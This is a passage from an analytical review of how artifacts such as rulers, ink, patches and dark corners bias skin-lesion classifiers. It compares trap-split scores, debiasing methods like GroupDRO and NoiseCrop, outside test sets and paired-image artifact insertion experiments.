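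The answer matters because the column correlates slightly more strongly with the diagnosis than any of the seven artifacts does. About 30% of the malignant images have the mark, compared with 16% of the benign ones, which gives a phi of 0.14. The strongest of the seven, patches, has a phi of −0.13. Doctors use the pattern of blood vessels in a lesion to help diagnose it, so someone who treated all eight columns as artifacts could train a classifier to ignore real medical evidence. Until the creators explain the column, it is safer to leave it out of any debiasing method.

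### Choosing a network without seeing the test

Choosing the network that scores best on a trap split's validation images can select the wrong one, because those images share the training bias. In the first 2020 split, the rule "ruler means malignant" has an AUC of 0.78 on the validation images but 0.11 on the test images. Selection by validation AUC would choose this rule over a classifier that uses only the lesion and has an AUC of 0.75 on both sets.

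In the 2020 experiments with Learning Not to Learn, Bissoto and colleagues used the validation images only to choose which network from the first half of training went into the unlearning phase. They always reported the result after the hundredth pass of that phase. In 2022, they used validation images drawn at random from the training set to choose the settings for every method, including standard training.

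The developers of GroupDRO recommend choosing settings on a validation set in which all artifacts are equally represented. Bissoto and colleagues fairly object that nobody knows all the biases in advance. But GroupDRO already requires artifact labels for the training images, and the same labels could be used to balance the validation images for the seven known artifacts, for example by giving more weight to malignant images without rulers.

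The practical obstacle is that the first 2020 split has only six malignant validation images without a ruler. If these six had the same total weight as the 45 with a ruler, each would count for a twelfth of the malignant score, so one unusual lesion could decide which network scores best. The 2022 study's 2,060 validation images would reduce this problem, although their labels are inferred.

GroupDRO's score rises from 0.68 to 0.77 when its settings are chosen using the trap test, which suggests how much a better way of choosing settings could help. Bissoto and colleagues call this version an oracle and present it only as an upper limit. They note that many methods fail completely without such information. They credit their detailed environments with making GroupDRO less sensitive to its settings, but the paper doesn't test this explanation by comparing them with coarser ones.

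A developer can't use the oracle's method in practice, because it requires diagnosed images from the clinic where the classifier will be used, or at least knowledge of how artifacts and diagnoses are correlated there. For GroupDRO without NoiseCrop, 0.68 is therefore the fair score to compare with other methods. The gap between 0.68 and the oracle's 0.77 is how much the score may drop without that knowledge.

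## Does a trap score predict behaviour on other images?

A trap score poorly predicts how well a classifier will do on images from other sources. In 2020, the version of ResNet-18 with the best trap score had the worst score on the Atlas. In 2022, strengthening the bias in training drastically lowered scores on the trap test but barely changed them on four outside test sets.

A trap split tests whether a network can be made to rely on artifacts, not whether a network trained on ordinary images does. The best evidence on the second question comes from adding an artifact to an image and checking whether the network's diagnosis changes.

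### The 2020 networks on the Atlas

Bissoto and colleagues also tested their 2020 networks on the Atlas's 872 dermoscopy images and 839 clinical photographs of the same lesions. The table compares only networks of the same design.

| Network | Method | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopy | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | Standard training | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Inception-v4 | Average backgrounds | 0.558 | 0.724 | – |
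| ResNet-18 | Standard training | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| ResNet-18 | Average backgrounds | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| ResNet-18 | Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

Inception-v4 did little better than chance on the trap test but had an AUC of 0.785 on the Atlas. When the team trained it on the whole ISIC 2018 subset with its natural correlations, its Atlas AUC was 0.835. So the amplified bias lowered the Atlas AUC by at most 0.05, and some of that is probably due to the smaller training set.

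With the same network, ResNet-18, Learning Not to Learn raised AUC by 0.038 on the dermoscopy images and by 0.024 on the clinical ones, though the clinical gain is within the reported margins. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that the method helped only on clinical images, but they seem to be comparing ResNet-152 (0.701) with Inception-v4 (0.634), which differ in architecture as well as debiasing.

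Average backgrounds improved both networks' trap scores but worsened their Atlas scores. Errors in the Atlas's lesion outlines may again explain part of the decline.

A simple model shows how two networks can swap places between tests. Suppose a network's scores for malignant and benign lesions follow bell curves of equal width whose centres are *d* standard deviations apart, and a ruler adds *w* to any score. If *m* and *b* are the shares of malignant and benign images with a ruler, then

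$$\text{AUC} = \big[mb+(1-m)(1-b)\big]\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{\sqrt2}\right) + m(1-b)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d+w}{\sqrt2}\right) + (1-m)b\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d-w}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

The first term covers pairs in which both images have a ruler or neither does, and the other two cover pairs in which only one does. Suppose network A classifies lesions well but is strongly affected by rulers (*d* = 1.5, *w* = 2), while network B is mediocre at classifying lesions but unaffected by rulers (*d* = 0.8, *w* = 0).

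| Test images | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First 2020 trap test (rulers in 8% of malignant, 86% of benign) | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Rulers in half of each | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| No rulers | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Network B scores much higher on the trap test but is the worse choice for a clinic where rulers are unrelated to the diagnosis. A trap score depends on both how well a network diagnoses from the lesion itself and how much artifacts influence it, while a score on images with few artifacts depends mainly on how well it diagnoses from the lesion.

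### Four outside test sets

In 2022, Bissoto and colleagues trained networks at every bias factor from 0 to 1 and tested them on images from three other collections: PH2 (a small dermoscopy collection), PAD-UFES-20 (smartphone photographs) and Derm7pt (the Atlas again, with its dermoscopy and clinical images tested separately). They compared standard training with GroupDRO, which prioritises the environment with the highest error, and with GroupDRO plus NoiseCrop, which hides the background of the test images. They published curves but no table of scores, so the comparison below gives only the direction of each effect, as they describe it.

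| Test set | Images | Artifacts | GroupDRO alone | GroupDRO with NoiseCrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PH2 | 200 | Dark corners, hair | Better at every factor | Worse |
| PAD-UFES-20 | 531 | Ink, hair | Not described separately | Better at every factor |
| Derm7pt, clinical | 839 | Hair, rulers of another style, a few dark corners | Better at high factors | Worse |
| Derm7pt, dermoscopy | 872 | Hair, rulers of another style, a few dark corners | No gain | Worse |

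As the training bias factor grew, scores fell slightly on PH2 and rose slightly on PAD-UFES-20, changing far less than they did on the trap tests. Training a network on strongly biased images therefore did little visible harm to its performance on images where the biases were not reversed.

Bissoto and colleagues say their debiasing methods beat standard training on three of the four sets, but that count depends on choosing, for each set, whether to use NoiseCrop. A clinic would have to make that choice before seeing the results, and the full method with NoiseCrop won only on PAD-UFES-20.

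### Did the networks learn to ignore known artifacts?

The team noticed that debiasing worked best on PH2 and PAD-UFES-20, whose dark corners and ink resemble those in the training images. They infer that the networks learned to avoid the artifacts used to define the environments but did not learn to prefer clinically meaningful features.

The pattern is weak evidence. If debiasing worked best on two of the four sets for reasons unrelated to artifacts, there would still be a one in six chance that those were the two with familiar artifacts. The gain on Derm7pt's clinical images at high bias factors doesn't fit the pattern, since the artifacts in those images look different. PH2 is also so small that a few unusual melanomas could change the ranking of two methods.

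Other results keep the first half of the inference plausible. On the strongest trap test, GroupDRO raised the AUC by 0.10 when the background was visible, but by almost nothing when NoiseCrop hid it. In the simple model, this suggests that GroupDRO lowered *w* and left *d* about the same. If so, it would help only where familiar artifacts mislead the network.

*Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* gives a more direct example. A network trained on images without dark corners tended to classify images with them as melanoma. When the researchers added artificial dark corners to the training images, the network correctly classified more of the non-melanomas. Training on images of both diagnoses with dark corners appears to have taught the network to ignore them.

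The second half of the inference is harder to support. A network that ignores artifacts has to base its diagnosis on something else, and in many images that will be the lesion. The lack of a gain on Derm7pt's dermoscopy images suggests that GroupDRO didn't make the network better at diagnosing from lesions. It doesn't show that GroupDRO failed to make the network rely on them more, because such a shift would barely change the score if the images contain few familiar artifacts to mislead the network.

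The poor results with NoiseCrop have several possible causes. Bissoto and colleagues doubt that the random colours are to blame, because NoiseCrop gave their best results on the 2019 competition images. But it did so only when the bias was strong. On a strongly biased trap test, hiding the reversed artifacts helps the classifier more than the unfamiliar colours and the lost information about skin and size harm it. When a collection has few such artifacts, hiding them helps little, and mostly the harm remains.

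The team favours a more worrying explanation. Hiding the background may remove other spurious clues that the outside collections share with the training images. If so, these clues inflate the scores of standard training and GroupDRO on those collections. The published results fit both explanations.

The PAD-UFES-20 results are hard to explain under either one. The score rises slightly with training bias, which suggests that some artifact there is correlated with the correct diagnosis, as ink would be if it were more common with melanomas. Hiding the background should then lower the score, but NoiseCrop raised it. Perhaps enlarging the lesion makes a phone photograph look more like dermoscopy, although the same step didn't help on Derm7pt's clinical photographs.

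### Adding an artifact to the same lesion

An external test uses different lesions, so a change in score can come from the lesions as well as the artifacts. Testing the same lesion with and without an artifact, using either separate photographs or an edited image, removes this ambiguity. This method works on any trained classifier.

*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, by Winkler and colleagues, is the most realistic of these experiments, because it used real ink and an approved medical device, a network its developers had trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopy images. Marking the skin increased false alarms from 17 to 58 and melanomas detected from 22 of 23 to all 23, as expected if ink raises every score.

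The team then cropped the marked images by hand to remove the ink. False alarms fell to 3 and the AUC rose to 0.993, which supports the idea that the ink had caused the errors. But that AUC is also higher than the 0.969 for the unmarked images, so cropping must have done more than remove ink. It may have removed other misleading features, or the network may work better when the lesion fills the frame.

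Mikołajczyk and colleagues found much smaller effects with other artifacts. They trained an EfficientNet-B2 network on 30,118 ordinary ISIC images, then pasted 25 artifacts, one at a time, into each of 7,530 test images. The network's F1 score was 0.920 on the unedited images. The table gives the average number of predictions that switched for each type of artifact.

| Artifact added | Malignant to benign | Benign to malignant | Share of all predictions | F1 afterwards |
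|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 24 | 104 | 1.7% | 0.890 |
| Dense hair | 90 | 19 | 1.4% | 0.884 |
| Ruler | 76 | 5 | 1.1% | 0.886 |
| Short hair | 67 | 10 | 1.0% | 0.887 |

Normal hair switched only 27 predictions. The five rulers that the team pasted in switched a mean of 81 predictions but a median of 29, so the mean depends heavily on one or two of them. Frames, unlike rulers, mostly switched predictions in the direction expected from their correlation with the diagnosis.

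These rates are small overall, but rulers switched about 7.5% of the malignant cases (76) to benign, and missing a melanoma is the more dangerous mistake. In the ink study, more than a third of the moles became false alarms. The difference could come from the artifact, the network or the cutoff for calling a lesion malignant. Counting switches also misses any change in score that doesn't cross the cutoff.

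Jin and Ghassemi used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to insert single artifacts into images and produce matched pairs. Across ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2, their classifiers were more sensitive to ink, rulers and patches than to the other artifacts. An artifact's natural correlation with the diagnosis doesn't fully predict this result. In the ISIC 2018 subset, patches and rulers are among the artifacts most strongly linked to the diagnosis, but ink is more weakly linked than gel borders. Ink and patches are also colourful and look nothing like skin, which may make a network sensitive to them whatever it has learned about them.

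Generated pairs can differ in more than the intended feature, a problem that pasted rulers and real ink largely avoid. Rahman and colleagues built a generator that adjusts seven structures doctors look for in a lesion. When they increased pigmentation, a separate network measured a rise of 3.2 standard deviations in pigmentation but 7.2 in blue-whitish veil, another of the seven. Before they corrected the colours, about four-fifths of their generated test images also fell outside the normal colour range of real ones. These figures don't apply to Jin and Ghassemi's pairs, which came from a different generator used for a different purpose, but the same kinds of unintended change are worth checking for.

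### The patch test

Insertion is especially useful for patches because it can test how a network handles melanomas with patches. No split of the ISIC 2018 subset can test this, since almost none of its patched images are malignant.

In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) did this with a classifier that scores each image by its similarity to a list of short descriptions and bases its diagnosis on those scores. A model that generates text from images produced the descriptions. It had been trained for this task on unlabelled photographs of plants and animals and was given no information about artifacts, but its descriptions for a set of 29,967 ISIC images included "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch".

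The experiment had four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the ordinary images.
2. Take the malignant test images that it classifies correctly and insert a patch into each. It now called 74.9% of them benign.
3. Use the descriptions of patches to find patched training images, and remove them. Known patch labels helped to choose which groups of descriptions to use.
4. Retrain the final classifier on the remaining images and repeat the patch test. The error rate fell to 59.9%.

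The first error rate is strong evidence that a network trained on ordinary data can rely on an artifact in a way that would harm patients. Some of the errors could occur because a patch covers part of the lesion or looks odd, but the classifier errs towards benign, as expected if it had learned from its ISIC training images that patches go with benign lesions.

The improvement is harder to interpret. The filter found 83.4% of the patched images, so 16.6% of them stayed in the training set. If these are all benign, as in the similar ISIC set described earlier, "patch means benign" still holds for every patched image in the filtered data, though there are fewer of them. This may be why most of the errors remain, and it suggests that adding patches to malignant training images might work better than removing patched benign ones.

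Part of the 15-point gain could also come from class balance rather than patches. Removing benign images raises the share of malignant ones in training, which makes a classifier more likely to predict cancer and so reduces its errors on malignant test images. Removing the same number of benign images at random would show how large this effect is.

### Errors in the 2019 competition

The 2019 ISIC competition provides evidence from many ordinary classifiers. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) analysed entries from 64 teams on 8,238 test images. Medical student research fellows labelled the images for hair lying over the lesion and for pen marks anywhere in the frame. Combalia and colleagues then compared the average errors of the 25 best algorithms on images with and without each feature.

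Hair and pen marks both lowered accuracy, by amounts that depended on the diagnosis. Pen marks were particularly harmful for melanoma. According to the recall figures Bissoto reports, the algorithms missed 30% of melanomas overall and 47% of those with pen marks.

This 17-point gap comes from comparing different melanomas, so ink may not have caused all of it. Doctors may mark lesions whose borders are unclear, for example, and those could be harder to diagnose even without ink. Ink had the opposite effect in Winkler and colleagues' study, probably because the training images differed.

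The hospital made an even larger difference. The best algorithm had a balanced accuracy (the share of images recognised for each diagnosis, averaged across diagnoses) of 82.0% on the images from Vienna and 58.8% on those from Barcelona, although both hospitals had also supplied training images. Some of the gap comes from diagnoses that were absent from training, but without them the median over all entries was still 68% for Vienna and 49% for Barcelona. Combalia and colleagues had designed the Barcelona set to be closer to clinical practice. A classifier could be unaffected by all seven artifacts and still do much worse on the Barcelona images.

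### When context is real evidence

Nearly all of these tests are open to the objection that some of what surrounds a lesion is useful for diagnosing it. Doctors use this context, since sun-damaged skin, for example, makes some diagnoses more likely. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei note that many modern classifiers also work best when the lesion isn't cut out of the image. If debiasing removes useful context, a lower score on outside images reflects a real loss in diagnostic performance.

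The objection is fair for methods that hide the background, such as NoiseCrop, because they remove skin along with artifacts. It is weaker for GroupDRO, which leaves the image intact. Context also does not always help, since cropping produced the best results in the ink study.

To judge whether a clue is legitimate, it helps to ask whether it would still be there if someone else took the photograph. The patient's skin and the lesion's size would be, whereas the camera's colours and the presence of a ruler depend on how the photograph was taken. Networks can use both kinds of clue at once. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier audit of five dermatology classifiers, which found that the classifiers used both the texture of the background skin and the colour balance of the image. Texture may contain medical evidence, but colour balance mostly reflects the camera and the light.

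Rulers are the difficult case, because a network could read the lesion's size from the markings or react only to the ruler's presence. The ruler's presence may predict cancer quite well within one clinic, but a classifier that uses it is repeating the suspicion that led the doctor to add the ruler. Pairs of images could separate the two uses. The second image in each pair would show the same lesion and ruler, but with the marks respaced so that the lesion appears to measure 4 millimetres instead of 8. A network that reads the scale should give the second image a lower cancer score, while one that reacts only to the ruler's presence should score both images the same.

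### Combining the two kinds of test

Paired images measure how much an artifact changes a classifier's output. Predicting the harm in a clinic also requires knowing how common the artifact is there. In Winkler and colleagues' study, ink raised the false-alarm rate by 38 percentage points. If 2.5% of a clinic's benign lesions had ink, the share found in the 2019 competition images, the clinic's overall false-alarm rate would rise by about one point. If the clinic marked every lesion before photographing it, the rate would rise by the full 38 points.

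Pairs test a finished classifier, usually by changing one artifact at a time, so they can miss the effect of several weak clues that occur together. They also don't show whether a network learned to associate the artifact with a diagnosis or is merely disturbed by it. A trap split tests training methods and covers real artifacts in their natural combinations. Comparing methods on the same biased images shows which ones avoid relying on artifacts even when those artifacts strongly predict the diagnosis in training.

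Simulated images could provide pairs with several artifacts at once. *OASIS* also produces masks that mark the artifact's pixels, so the difference between two images is known exactly. However, the skin is synthetic, and a network may react to it differently than to real skin.

Researchers could find out what a trap score predicts most directly by running both tests on the same networks. They could train networks at several bias factors, paste the same rulers into the same images, and measure how much each network's scores change. If the changes grew as trap scores fell, the trap score would be a good measure of reliance on rulers.

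The experiment would need a baseline, because a network can respond to an edit without having learned anything about the diagnosis. Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses and found that these also gave statistically significant responses to edited images. Dividing each response by the normal spread of that classifier's scores helped to separate the shuffled-diagnosis classifiers from those trained to detect a specific structure. The same comparison would show whether a classifier responds more strongly to a pasted ruler than one trained on shuffled diagnoses does.
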